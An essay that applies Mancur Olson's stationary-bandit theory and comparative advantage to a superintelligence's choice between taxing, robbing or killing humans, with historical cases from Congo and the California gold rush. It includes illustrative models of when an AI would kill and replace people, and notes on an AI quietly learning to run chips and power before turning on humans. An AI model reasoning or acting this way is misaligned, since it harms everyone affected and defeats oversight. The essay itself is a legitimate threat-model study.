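The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). In the 1920s, warlords ruled much of China, taxed their subjects heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing bandits and defeated a sizeable army led by White Wolf. Olson started from the puzzle of why most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits, even though he kept robbing them and the bandits soon moved on.

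Olson argues that a *roving bandit*, who takes all he can and leaves, soon finds little to steal, because farmers who expect such raids have little reason to grow anything worth stealing. A *stationary bandit* keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share. Farmers keep the rest, so they go on planting, and he ends up with more than he could get by raiding.

Suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain when nobody taxes it, and one sack fewer for each percentage point of tax. A 100% tax brings in nothing. A 50% tax brings in half of 50 sacks, or 25, while taxes of 40% and 60% bring in 24 each, so the ruler sets the tax at 50%. Since he gets half of any increase in the harvest, he would use 10 sacks to build a dam if it raised the harvest by more than 20. Olson calls this stake in other people's output an *encompassing interest*. It gives the ruler a reason to forbid murder, because every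 subject pays tax.

A ruler who expects to be gone soon loses this reason for restraint. One who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. Olson remarks that subjects therefore had a sincere reason to shout "long live the king".

To be worth more alive, people must also produce more than they consume. According to Olson, hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, since a captive could not find enough food beyond his own needs to make guarding him worthwhile. Slavery became common only among more advanced agricultural peoples.

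*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the theory from a military campaign in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2009 the army drove a rebel group, the FDLR, out of villages it had been taxing. The rebels retreated into the surrounding forest and began to pillage the same villages. The yearly rate of kidnapping per targeted village rose by 24 percentage points, of plunder by 10 and of rape by 18. The attacks lasted four to five years, until the state secured the area and the rebels moved away.

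The rebels seem to have attacked to steal, rather than to take revenge or regain their territory. They avoided villages where soldiers were staying, and they used informants to find out where the wealth was. Other rebel groups in the east of the country did not become more violent. One villager explained that armed groups without lasting control of a village prefer to pillage, because "there is nothing for them to save."

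Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) found in *On the Origins of the State* that armed groups in the same region also settled where they could collect taxes. When demand rose for coltan, a bulky mineral that miners cannot hide, armed groups moved to the mines, protected them and charged customs duties. Gold is easy to hide, so when demand for gold rose, the groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings.

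### A superintelligence that can tax

Thompson applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc for them. People own the zinc, and the superintelligence does not care about their welfare. If people can punish theft, and the theft would hurt them more than carrying out the punishment, the superintelligence expects them to punish it, so it buys the zinc instead.

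In a harder case, nobody can punish the superintelligence or escape from it. In each period it can buy zinc, steal all of it, or take part of it as a tax. Stealing brings in *S* in the first period but only *s* in each later one, because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce. A tax brings in *T* every period. The superintelligence never buys zinc, because taxing people is cheaper than paying them. If its discount factor is δ, then

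value of taxing = T / (1 − δ)

value of stealing = S + δs / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that taxing is at least as good as stealing when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. Stealing brings in 60 more than taxing in the first period and 30 less in every later one. For taxing to be optimal, the discount factor must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses are worth 270 today, so the superintelligence taxes, but at 0.5 they are worth only 30, so it steals.

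The same condition applies if people can flee to a rival superintelligence that takes less. Here *s* is what the thief can still collect after some of its people have left, and *T* is the most it can take without driving them away. Competition helps people by lowering *T*, since a superintelligence that takes 40 will lose them to a rival that takes 30. But a lower *T* also makes stealing more tempting. With *T* at 30 and the other numbers unchanged, the condition requires a discount factor of at least 0.78. People who flee also have to leave their land behind.

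In Thompson's bleakest case, the superintelligence has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. People can still make very little zinc until someone pays them for more, so stealing what they have is not worth the effort. The superintelligence can either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. Suppose it gets 24 by ignoring them and using its effort elsewhere, while the zinc would be worth 30 on delivery. It pays in advance if its discount factor over the wait is at least 24/30, or 0.8. People deliver the zinc because the superintelligence would otherwise take what little they have.

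Thompson adapted this case from a model of banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. He presents it as worse for people than taxation, but if the deal goes ahead they do better than under taxation, because they get the full price for their zinc. The real weakness is that withholding output protects only what people have not made yet, not a field, a forest or the ore in the ground.

The superintelligence might also force people to work. Thompson replies that a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output enough. By the same reasoning, such an owner would stop providing them to anyone too old or ill to repay the expense.

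### Are rulers patient enough?

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But it can still lose power without dying. Suppose it has a discount factor of 0.99 but a 40% chance each period of losing everything to a rival. Next period's income is then worth only 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, of this period's, which is below the 0.67 threshold, so it steals.

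Skaperdas and Vaidya object to Olson, among other reasons, because an autocrat's wealth attracts challengers from inside and outside the country. Even an autocrat who hopes to found a dynasty therefore cannot count on him or his heirs keeping power. He may also seize the property of anyone who looks like a threat.

Even a patient ruler may prefer his subjects to stay poor. Rich merchants may demand a share of power, education can make people want political change, and rebels can use new roads to reach the capital. Mobutu Sese Seko, the president of Zaire, is said to have told the president of Rwanda that he had been in power for thirty years and "never built one road". Rwanda had built roads, he added, and now its president's enemies were driving down them to get him. The political economist James Robinson reviewed twentieth-century dictatorships and concluded that those with dynastic ambitions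 were the most predatory. Olson's theory predicts the opposite, since a ruler who wants to pass the country on to his children should care most about its future.

If a superintelligence let people prosper, they could build another one, which might threaten the first even if merchants and rebels did not. The LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?* gives this as one reason to expect the first superintelligence to kill people. It might instead keep them alive but too poor to build anything dangerous.

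Subjects also need to believe that the ruler will not take more later. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that even if an old king respects the nobles' land, his heir may not. Olson accepted that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, because no court can overrule him. Thompson suggests that a superintelligence might commit itself, for example to a fixed tax schedule, so that people would produce more. It would have no heir to break the commitment, but people still could not enforce it. If they doubted the commitment, they would produce less and there would be less to tax.

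Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats stationary bandits much like profit-maximising firms, which Stalin and Mao were not. The objection is stronger against Olson's account of dictators than against Thompson's model, where the superintelligence wants only zinc. But it still gives reason not to assume that a real AI with absolute power would care mainly about revenue.

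### Replacing the people

Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk. But ranchers slaughter cattle that are worth more as beef than alive, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. Thompson's superintelligence can reduce people's output by stealing from them, but it cannot kill them and use their land and materials for something else.

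We can add this option to Thompson's model. The extension is not in his paper, and the numbers here are only illustrative. Let *r* be what the superintelligence gets in each later period after it has killed the people and put machines on their land. In the first period it takes everything they have, as a thief would, so

value of replacing people = S + δr / (1 − δ)

This is the formula for stealing with *r* in place of *s*. If *r* is 30, the superintelligence prefers taxing people to killing and replacing them only if its discount factor is at least 60/70, or about 0.86. If *r* is 50, killing and replacing them is better at any discount factor, because it brings in 100 instead of 40 in the first period and 50 instead of 40 in every later one.

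Building the machines would take resources, which gives people some protection. The last column of the table subtracts a one-off cost of 200.

| Discount factor | Tax people | Steal but leave them alive | Replace them (r = 50) | Replace them at a cost of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 150 | −50 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 550 | 350 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 5,050 | 4,850 |

With this cost, a superintelligence with a discount factor of 0.5 steals, one with 0.9 taxes and one with 0.99 kills everyone. Taxing is best only for discount factors between about 0.67 and 0.93. Thompson relies on patience to protect people, but here too much patience is as dangerous as too little. Similarly, patience could lead a side to fight a rival to avoid having to deter it forever.

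Thompson briefly discusses a self-sufficient superintelligence in his conclusion. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a side effect of its other activities, in which case they could pay it to stop. But a superintelligence that doesn't need human workers could still want the land they live on. To keep the land, people would have to offer the superintelligence more than the land was worth to it.

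In a footnote, he also argues from comparative advantage that human labour would still be useful, because a superintelligence could leave zinc production to people and use its computing power for something more valuable, such as designing nanomachines.

### Trading with someone who is worse at everything

The economist David Ricardo used comparative advantage to explain why two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs only 170. The two countries can still produce more in total if each specialises.

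Suppose a superintelligence and Ben have 10 fields each. The superintelligence can get 10 loaves or 10 shirts from a field, and Ben can get 4 loaves or 1 shirt. Both want equal numbers of loaves and shirts. The superintelligence is better at making both, but it gives up one shirt for each loaf, while Ben gives up only a quarter of a shirt. Ben therefore has a comparative advantage in bread.

Without trade, the superintelligence makes 50 loaves and 50 shirts, and Ben makes 8 of each. Suppose they trade at a rate of five loaves for three shirts. Ben uses all his land for bread, makes 40 loaves, and sells 25 of them for 15 shirts. The superintelligence makes 30 loaves and 70 shirts. After trading, it has 55 of each and Ben has 15 of each.

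| | Superintelligence has | Ben has |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 loaves, 50 shirts | 8 loaves, 8 shirts |
| Trade | 55 loaves, 55 shirts | 15 loaves, 15 shirts |
| Superintelligence takes Ben's fields | 100 loaves, 100 shirts | nothing |

Both of them do better with trade than without it. But if the superintelligence has enough machines to farm all 20 fields, it can get nearly twice as much by taking Ben's land. Even if it could get only 2 loaves or 2 shirts from each of his fields, half as many loaves as Ben gets, it would end up with 60 of each, more than it gets from trade. Ricardo's result does not rule this out, because it compares trade only with each side working alone.

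*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that this comparison depends on ownership. Ricardo's countries can always refuse a bad deal and make their own cloth and wine. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still gain by assigning each country the work that suited it best, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted for them.

The gains from trade can be very small compared with the gains from theft. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the AI trades two hamburgers for one of the person's videos, it saves 10 joules. If it instead took the 10,000 joules that the person spent on that video, it could make 500 videos.

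The post estimates that if the person could make 100 videos and the world would end after a day, the AI would attack even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. This estimate leaves out the trade the AI would give up by attacking. A hundred swaps would save it 1,000 joules and a successful attack would gain it a million, so it would need about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Those odds are still terrible for the person, but they improve if a failed attack would lose the AI many years of trade or end its existence.

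### Horses, conquered peoples and ants

People who doubt that trade will protect humans often point to horses. The US horse population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, according to *Will we ever run out of new jobs*. Owners slaughtered the horses they no longer needed and did not replace them. A horse could pull a cart as well in 1960 as in 1915, but engines could do the same work.

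The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo reply that people differ from horses because they have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. This may be true of the machines that have replaced workers so far, but it is much less likely to be true of a superintelligence. People would still have a comparative advantage in something, but Ricardo's model doesn't guarantee that they could earn enough from it to live on.

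*Wages under superintelligence* describes how wages could fall. If a superintelligence can produce more with every machine than people can, it can outbid them for the machines, and workers will be left with what they can make with their bare hands. A commenter objected that people could leave that economy and live by themselves, as the Amish do, but that would work only as long as nobody took their farms.

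*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's theory never applied to horses, because they did not agree to work for their owners and could not leave. The same is true of conquered peoples. Yudkowsky had written of the native population of the Americas that "their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." The post replies that Europeans could still have become richer by trading peacefully, though perhaps not as rich as by taking the land. Some conquerors take both the land and the labour. Conquered people may be more likely to die where the conqueror cannot make them work, and the killing of Native people in California's gold rush helps to test this.

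Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, disputes another common argument, that AI would not trade with humans because humans do not trade with ants. She replies that we would trade with ants if we could talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, mend things in places people cannot reach, and chase other insects off crops. By her estimate, a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of food a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, so hiring the colony for $5 would be good value. Killing the ants would get us almost none of this. We do not hire them because we cannot explain the job or the pay, and an AI would not have this problem with people.

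Grace's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks the strong never have a use for the weak. But a commenter pointed out that trade with ants would also require that there be no cheaper technology for the same jobs, such as ants engineered to eat less. Humans have already done something similar by breeding wolves into dogs that guard sheep, rather than bargaining with wolves to do it. Grace accepts that people could eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us, although she expects us to keep some niche uses for a while.

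In Thompson's model, the ants show that *T* can be above zero even when one side is vastly more capable, and the dogs and horses show that *r* can overtake *T*. *But why would the AI kill us?* expects the same to happen to people, because an AI that could rearrange their atoms could make a better trading partner out of them. It notes that the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around.

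An AI might spare people if it cared about them even slightly. One commenter on the post estimated that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by perhaps a month. If so, a tiny preference for people's survival or for their deaths would matter more than the gain. The post argues that making an AI care even a little is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. The commenter thought people were more likely to die in a war between AIs, where being a few days faster could decide who won.

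### How long would an AI need people?

An AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself as well. The research group AI Impacts gives two main reasons: people run the power stations and make the spare parts that keep electricity flowing, and they make the specialised chips (GPUs) that AI runs on, which last about five to seven years. Making new chips takes a worldwide supply chain with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

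Neyer made a similar point about power stations and chip factories, and Ngo answered that this was no argument against gradually replacing people with machines. AI Impacts adds that a superintelligence might well work out how to do everything itself, but it could not be sure without trying. Robots with hands as good as ours would not be enough, since most people could not run a chip factory either. An AI could instead persuade or force the right engineers to keep working, but it would need the cooperation of many people in many countries.

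An AI that did not care about the distant future might kill everyone anyway. AI Impacts replies that the AI would also have less reason to seize resources. But such an AI could still attack recklessly, and AI Impacts accepts that a murder-suicide is possible.

We can use the extended model to estimate how much this dependence protects people. Suppose r is 50, building the machines is free, and the AI loses everything if it kills people before it can manage without them. At a discount factor of 0.9, killing them now is worth 550 if it works. The AI could instead tax them for five periods while it learned to replace them, then kill them safely. That plan is worth about 489, so killing them now is better only if the AI is more than 89% sure that it can already manage alone. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would need to be about 99% sure. A patient AI has a strong reason to wait, but it still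 kills everyone afterwards. To justify killing people immediately, the AI would need to be more certain if it could learn faster, and less certain if people might discover the plan or switch it off while it waited.

The lifetime of a chip limits how long an AI could run on its existing chips after killing everyone, provided it could keep the power on. If it could build a new chip factory within that time, it would not need to have one before it attacked, so chip lifetime is not a measure of how long people are safe. A commenter on the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days but thought the post had overlooked obvious ways for it to shorten that period, though nobody in the exchange estimated how long the period would be.

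AI Impacts hopes that people would have some warning, because it is much easier to notice an AI learning to make chips or run its own power grid than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. That is probably right if the AI has to practise in secret. But companies have commercial reasons to automate power stations and chip factories, and if they succeed, an AI could learn everything it needs while doing its assigned work.

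## The California gold rush: contracts among miners, killing of Native people

In January 1848 a carpenter found gold at John Sutter's sawmill in California, which American troops had occupied during a war with Mexico. Over the next few years, tens of thousands of strangers divided up the goldfields with surprisingly little bloodshed. Over roughly the same period, vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed thousands of Native Californians. The miners were fairly evenly matched with one another, but once enough of them had arrived, they were far stronger than the Native Californians. California is therefore a rough test of how much equal strength discourages people from killing for resources.

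### Strangers on land without law

In *The California Gold Rush* (1977), the economist John Umbeck asked what people do when they want the same land and no government assigns it. In February 1848 the military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights without replacing them. He could hardly have enforced new ones, since soldiers earned $7 a month and many deserted for the mines. The miners were trespassing on federal land until 1866, when Congress first passed a mining law for California.

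By the end of 1848 there were between 5,000 and 10,000 miners. Umbeck found few reports of violence that year, although he believed that nearly every miner carried a gun. But Lavoie writes in *A Court of the People* that most men left their guns in San Francisco to lighten their load. Within six months the known goldfields had spread to over 10,000 square miles, so moving to another site was easier than fighting.

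Land became scarce in 1849, when nearly 40,000 people arrived in San Francisco by sea. The miners held meetings, divided the goldfields into districts and voted on rules for each. Umbeck collected nearly 200 of these agreements, about 40% of the total by his estimate. At Jackass Gulch, for example, a man could occupy one claim of up to 100 feet square. Once there was enough water to work the claim, he lost it if he stayed away for five days without a good reason, such as sickness. A jury of five settled disputes.

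Umbeck's explanation is that exclusive rights are worth more on more valuable land, while the cost of negotiating and guarding them rises more slowly than their value. Suppose this cost is $50 plus a fifth of the claim's value. Securing a $50 claim would cost $60, which is more than the claim is worth, but securing a $200 claim would cost $90, so an agreement would be worthwhile.

The prediction depends on the cost rising more slowly than the value. Umbeck had to assume this, but it isn't always true. In Nigeria, for example, the discovery of oil led to more conflict instead of clear property rights (Boyce and Bruner 2009, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*).

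Umbeck acknowledges in a note that reported crime in California rose sharply after 1849, so his evidence of peace is strongest for the year when land was still plentiful. But most of the later crime may not have been about mining claims, since McDowell (2012) writes in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* that Americans almost never fought one another over them.

### Force or fairness?

In 1981 Umbeck argued that the size of a claim reflected its holder's ability to use force. Kimbrough (2011), in *Invasion, Self-Defense and Third-Party Enforcement*, and McDowell both describe the theory. A miner who spent a day fighting for more ground lost a day of digging, so fighting made sense only if the ground he won was worth more than the gold he would have dug. If everyone could work out how fighting would divide the land, they could agree on that division without fighting, as two sides do when they settle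 within the bargaining range. Equally strong miners would then get claims of equal size on equally good land, and smaller claims where the land was richer.

Claim sizes fit this fairly well. The Kelsey district's 1856 rules allowed a miner 5,000 square feet in a newly discovered ravine but 9,000 on ground that miners had already worked, which presumably had less gold left.

But people who wanted to give every man an equal chance might have chosen the same sizes. Force and fairness lead to much the same division among equals, so we can't tell from the sizes which was responsible. Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, favour a cultural explanation, arguing that shared beliefs about equality, respect for property and rewards for work helped the miners settle on rules they were willing to defend.

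McDowell thinks these beliefs were too vague to explain the rules. People in the eastern states also considered their property law fair, but it let owners leave land idle, which the miners' rules did not. Miners in Brazil and other countries have since developed similar claims without knowing about California, so McDowell suspects that geology matters more than American values. McDowell also objects to Umbeck's theory because a man who fights with guns risks his life as well as his time, so he cannot simply compare a day's fighting with a day's digging. The risk of death makes agreement more attractive, but it also makes the size of the claims harder to predict.

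Cases in which one side was stronger are more informative. On one river bar, newcomers soon outnumbered the first arrivals, who had taken large claims. A meeting voted to cut the claims to 40 feet, and the owners could not stop it. Umbeck notes that if miners are about equally good shots, the majority would also win a fight. Sutter was in an even weaker position. He tried to charge miners up to half of the gold they found, but had to lower his demand to a third and then drop it when a party from Oregon refused to pay. Miners eventually took almost everything he had, and he died in poverty.

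The rules about sickness are harder to explain by force. A man too ill to work his claim was probably also too ill to defend it, but the rules at Jackass Gulch and Kelsey kept it for him. He relied on other miners' support for the rules rather than his own strength, though they had a selfish reason to give it, since any of them might fall ill.

### The right to take over a claim

Umbeck called the result private property. Karen Clay and Gavin Wright disputed this in *Order Without Law* (2005) and *Gold Rush Legacy* (2012). They argue that the rules were at least as much about replacing claim holders as about protecting them. Only a few sites were very rich, so most miners dug just long enough to judge a claim and then moved on. If a holder stopped working, someone else could "jump" his claim, and jumping was the most common way to get a claim. The table shows how many of 52 early codes, written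 between 1850 and 1852, included each provision.

| Provision | Codes that include it |
|---|---|
| Limit on the size of a claim | 52 |
| Limit on the number of claims a miner may occupy | 47 |
| Requirement to work the claim | 42 |
| Permission to sell or transfer it | 36 |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 24 |
| Restrictions on foreign miners | 8 |
| Definition of an abandoned claim | 4 |

Most codes required miners to work their claims, but very few defined abandonment. According to Clay and Wright, this led to constant insecurity and litigation. McDowell compares an early claim to an armchair in a crowded Starbucks. A customer can leave a coat on it while getting another coffee, but someone else will sit down if the customer is gone too long.

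Umbeck has good evidence that claims had value. Miners paid thousands of dollars for the richer ones and dug ditches that might earn nothing for months or years. Gold production hardly changed after 1866, when the federal government began to offer full ownership. Together, these facts suggest that a miner expected to keep his claim as long as he worked it, which is compatible with Clay and Wright's point that he could lose it by stopping.

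Kimbrough tested their explanation in a computer simulation where agents search a grid for resources and can invade one another's land. Rights were less secure when resources were scarce, particularly if a few sites were much richer than the rest. Boyce and Bruner suggest another cause: as the number of miners grew, each had more reason to let someone else protect other people's claims.

Miners in the goldfields could take from one another only when their rules allowed it, so the goldfields fit neither the standard market model nor the jungle. *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* found that this worked because each miner expected other claim holders to defend their rights. When miners disagreed, they went to arbitrators and accepted the decision. Kanazawa, in *Efficiency and/or Fairness*, found the same among companies that dammed rivers to reach the gold in the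 riverbed. A dam could flood the claims upstream, but there is little evidence that miners tore dams down in response.

Agreement was less common in disputes over other land. *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence* (Clay 2005) studies California's squatter wars of the 1850s and 1860s, in which the two sides could have signed enforceable contracts to limit the damage from uncertain ownership but rarely did. Evidence from the wider American West is mixed. *You gotta fight for your right* (Edwards and Robinson 2019) found that homestead claims, which settlers had to protect themselves, led to only a negligible increase in homicides. But *Property Rights and Violence* (Petach) found that more people died violently between 1850 and 1880 where fencing was more expensive, which fits the models in which peace depends on how easily people can protect what they own.

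### People outside the agreement

McDowell notes that Americans, despite their restraint with each other, used force to expel other ethnic groups, and that modern gold rushes are also fairly peaceful except between tribes or ethnic groups. California introduced a tax of $20 a month on foreign miners in 1850, repealed it in 1851, and brought it back at $3 a month in 1852. In *Mining Camp Democracy*, Limbaugh (2022) reviews historians who describe white men suppressing minorities by fear and force. Limbaugh also warns that the written codes are an unreliable guide to what miners did, so the small number of codes that restricted foreigners may understate how badly miners treated them.

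At first, Native people were workers and trading partners. In 1847 Sutter estimated that 289 white people and more than 22,000 Native people lived in the area around his fort. After the discovery of gold, he agreed to give the Native people near his mill $200 worth of goods a year if they respected his property. Miners hired Native workers and sometimes paid them an ounce of cloth for an ounce of gold. Merchants cheated them with heavy weights. But by the autumn of 1848, competition had raised their pay to the equivalent of $20 a day, about what white miners earned. Some labour was forced, as when a jailer took ten Native prisoners to the goldfields and made them dig for him until other miners helped them escape.

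Non-Native people soon outnumbered Native people in California. By 1852 officials had recorded about 224,000 non-Native residents. The Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873, according to UCLA's page on *An American Genocide*, a book by the historian Benjamin Madley.

### Counting the dead

Madley pieced together hundreds of incidents from army records, newspapers and other sources, the North Coast Journal reports. His list of killings, with sources, fills nearly 200 pages of appendices, according to The Nation's *Naming America's Own Genocide*. In Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*, he says that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed at least 9,492 to 16,094 Native Californians between 1846 and 1873, and probably many more. There were more than 370 massacres.

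Other estimates are much lower. The table compares those listed in Wikipedia's *California genocide* with the fall in population of about 120,000.

| Source of estimate | Native people killed | Compared with the fall in population |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson | No more than 2,000 | Under 2% |
| Cook | 4,300 | 4% |
| California Secretary of State | 4,500 | 4% |
| Madley | 9,492–16,094 | 8–13% |

Counting incidents can miss unrecorded killings and repeat exaggerated reports. But even Madley's higher figure equals only about an eighth of the fall in population. In a lecture that USC Dornsife reported, he said that Native people also died from disease, exposure, starvation and dislocation.

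The percentages do not measure how much of the decline killing caused. Births offset some of the deaths, so more than 120,000 people may have died in these years, and killing young people also reduced later births. Violence probably also caused some of the other deaths indirectly, when settlers drove people from the land that fed them and they starved.

Madley argues that the killing was genocide under the United Nations definition, which requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part. Someone could intend to destroy a group for its own sake or to get its land. Hudson's theorem covers only killing to get goods, so people who killed out of hatred are not evidence for it.

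### Who paid for the killing

Much of the money for killing Native people was public. The journalist Erin Blakemore writes that Governor Burnett set aside state funds to arm militias, and that the US Army helped supply the weapons. Local governments offered bounties for the killings and paid settlers for stealing their victims' horses. Umbeck writes that the state also reimbursed miners for the cost of defending themselves against Native people.

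Attackers also ran little risk. A militia of 116 men attacked the Tolowa people on the last day of 1854, killing hundreds and suffering one casualty.

Vigilantes killed at least 6,460 Native people, about two-thirds of Madley's lower estimate of the total killed. Madley argues that the militia campaigns encouraged vigilantes by showing that the state would reward killers instead of punishing them.

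Public money can make an attack profitable for the attacker even when the public loses by it. Suppose land is worth $100 to a settler, and driving off its owners would cost $150. Without help, he leaves them alone. If the state pays $100 of the cost, he gains $50 by attacking. He and the taxpayers together still lose $50, and the people who lived there lose far more. The subsidy also weakens the owners' position in any negotiation, since attacking them would now cost him only $50.

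### Power, labour, law or race?

Differences in power explain much of how settlers treated Native people. Sutter paid his Native neighbours to leave his property alone when they greatly outnumbered the settlers, and the mass killing came as the newcomers became the stronger side. But power better explains why settlers could take the land than why they killed people who could not stop them. Newsweek repeats a report of four ranchers who tracked a group of Yana people to a cave and killed 30 of them, including children.

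Native workers also became easier to replace. In 1848 miners competed to hire them, but within a few years there were many more people to dig for gold. This fits the model in which the strong kill people once they can use the land without their labour. However, Native labour was still worth something, and this did not prevent the killing. Settlers took between 10,000 and 27,000 Native people as forced labourers, including 4,000 to 7,000 children.

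Part of the reason may be that the people who wanted labourers could not control the people who wanted land. A vigilante had no stake in what his victims produced, so he lost nothing by killing a farm worker, even if the killing deprived a rancher of labour. In Olson's terms, the settlers were more like many roving bandits than one stationary bandit, and the state paid some of their expenses.

Whom the law protected mattered more than whether there was much law. The goldfields had hardly any in 1848, when miners rarely fought one another and Native workers could earn as much as white miners. California became a state in 1850, and the next year it told judges to follow the miners' own customs in disputes over claims. The state also funded the militias that killed Native people.

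Racial ideology helps explain why that protection did not extend to Native people. The miners gave land to whoever occupied and used it first, but did not apply this rule to the people who had been there before them. A white miner had reason to support rules that protected the sick because he might fall ill himself, but he would never become Native, so he had no such reason to protect Native people. Barnett doubted that AIs could agree on whom to rob without endangering their own property, but white miners had an obvious way to decide, which was by race.

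The most plausible explanation for the killing is that race determined whom the miners' agreements left out, and that being left out was deadly because the miners were more powerful than the people they excluded. Race alone does not explain the timing, because prejudice existed before 1849. It also does not explain why Americans mostly taxed and expelled foreign miners, whom they also disliked, rather than hunting them down. Foreign miners may have been safer because they could leave and had no long-held land where Americans wanted to mine.

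The newcomers' numbers, the supply of replacement workers and the state's support for killing all grew within a few years, so we cannot tell from this episode alone how much each cause contributed. To separate their effects, we would need to compare California with places where only some of them changed.

The killers also had different aims, rather than a single utility function. They included officials who approved payments, soldiers under orders, men who wanted bounties, and settlers who wanted land or revenge. Some of these aims conflicted, since every death left settlers who wanted labour with one fewer possible worker. Even if many of the killers gained from killing, this would not show that it was the best choice for the settlers as a whole. Hudson's theorem, by contrast, is about a single agent that keeps everything it takes.

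## Experiments in which people and language models may take by force

Researchers in a laboratory can change one condition at a time and set what each participant gains by fighting, whereas several possible causes of the killing in gold-rush California changed at once. Economists have run such experiments with people since the late 1990s, and other researchers have recently run them with language models.

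The experiments with people test only half of Hudson's slogan, because participants can take one another's money but cannot kill one another. Most participants are students playing for small sums, and their usual habits affect how they play. *Security of Property as a Public Good* compares people in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States in a game that allowed theft. Participants from countries with more trust were more likely not to steal at the start.

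Students and commercial language models are not a random sample of possible agents. In Thorstad's terms, their behaviour is evidence about what some agents pursue, not about what would be useful to most possible agents.

### Guns and butter for real money

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the paradox of power, the tendency of poorer contestants to gain on richer ones. In 24 sessions with 279 participants, pairs of people played a version of Ann and Ben's game with the common pool of bread.

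Abbink's review, *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, counts 12 versions of the game. The two sides' resources ranged from equal to very unequal, decisiveness was either 1 or 4, and participants either kept the same partner or changed partners every round.

The model predicted behaviour well. People fought somewhat less than in the equilibrium, but far more than if each pair had tried to maximize its combined earnings. They fought harder when decisiveness was 4. The poor gained on the rich in exactly the cases where the theory predicted they would.

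The main exception was that poor participants generally held something back when the theory predicted they would put everything into fighting. Abbink points out that they could not spend more than they had, so any mistake would have looked like restraint.

Participants who kept the same partner cooperated more, and choices in the sixteenth round were further from the equilibrium than choices overall. Durham and colleagues suggest that people were learning to cooperate, though self-interest still dominated.

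People are not generally reluctant to fight. In a simpler game, two people compete for a fixed prize of, say, £20, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. In equilibrium, each spends £5, but according to Abbink, people in such experiments regularly spend substantially more, perhaps because they enjoy beating someone.

Carter and Anderton (2001), whose experiment Abbink also reviews, tested the model in which Ben builds a wall before Ann decides whether to attack. They set the effectiveness of attack at three levels, and at the lowest the model predicts no attacks. Over half of all outcomes matched the predictions exactly, as did more than two-thirds of those in the final rounds. Attackers made their most profitable choice 86.3% of the time, and defenders, who had to guess what the attackers would do, made theirs 64.8% of the time.

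This is good evidence that a model can predict peace without assuming it. Participants with weak weapons could attack but stood to gain more by leaving the other person alone, while those with stronger weapons had a reason to attack. The model predicted the choices of both groups.

In an experiment by Duffy and Kim (2005), groups of ten people each chose whether to produce or to rob producers. In one version, a government that gained from higher production set how much every producer had to spend on defence. Its best choice was to require just enough to make robbery unprofitable. Groups with a government settled into the predicted pattern faster. In one of the three sessions without a government, producers spent so little on defence that at times everyone became a robber and there was nothing to steal. With only three sessions of each version, this could have been chance.

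In Durham and colleagues' game, arms always decide who gets what, so players cannot build weapons and then keep the peace. Baier, Seelos and Rittmannsberger (2024) separated the decision to arm from the decision to start a conflict, and found more conflicts when the two sides had unequal resources. So a wide gap between rich and poor can make a fight more likely, even if fighting narrows that gap, as the paradox of power predicts.

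### A jungle with six people in it

The economists Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson (2008) designed an experiment to be closer to Thomas Hobbes's war of all against all. Six people earned money in a quiz and could then spend it on attack or defence, or keep it. They could rob one another at any moment rather than in turns. An attacker's chance of success depended on their spending on attack relative to the victim's spending on defence. Participants kept whatever money they had at the end.

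Abbink reports that groups went home with between 14% and 71% of what they could have earned. Under these rules, theft only moves money from one person to another, so most of the loss must have come from spending on attack and defence.

Some groups learned to cooperate as the session went on, while others got worse. Abbink concludes that anarchy led neither to constant war nor to universal cooperation. Because no one has calculated an equilibrium for the game, we can't tell whether the peaceful groups were being generous or had worked out that fighting wasn't profitable.

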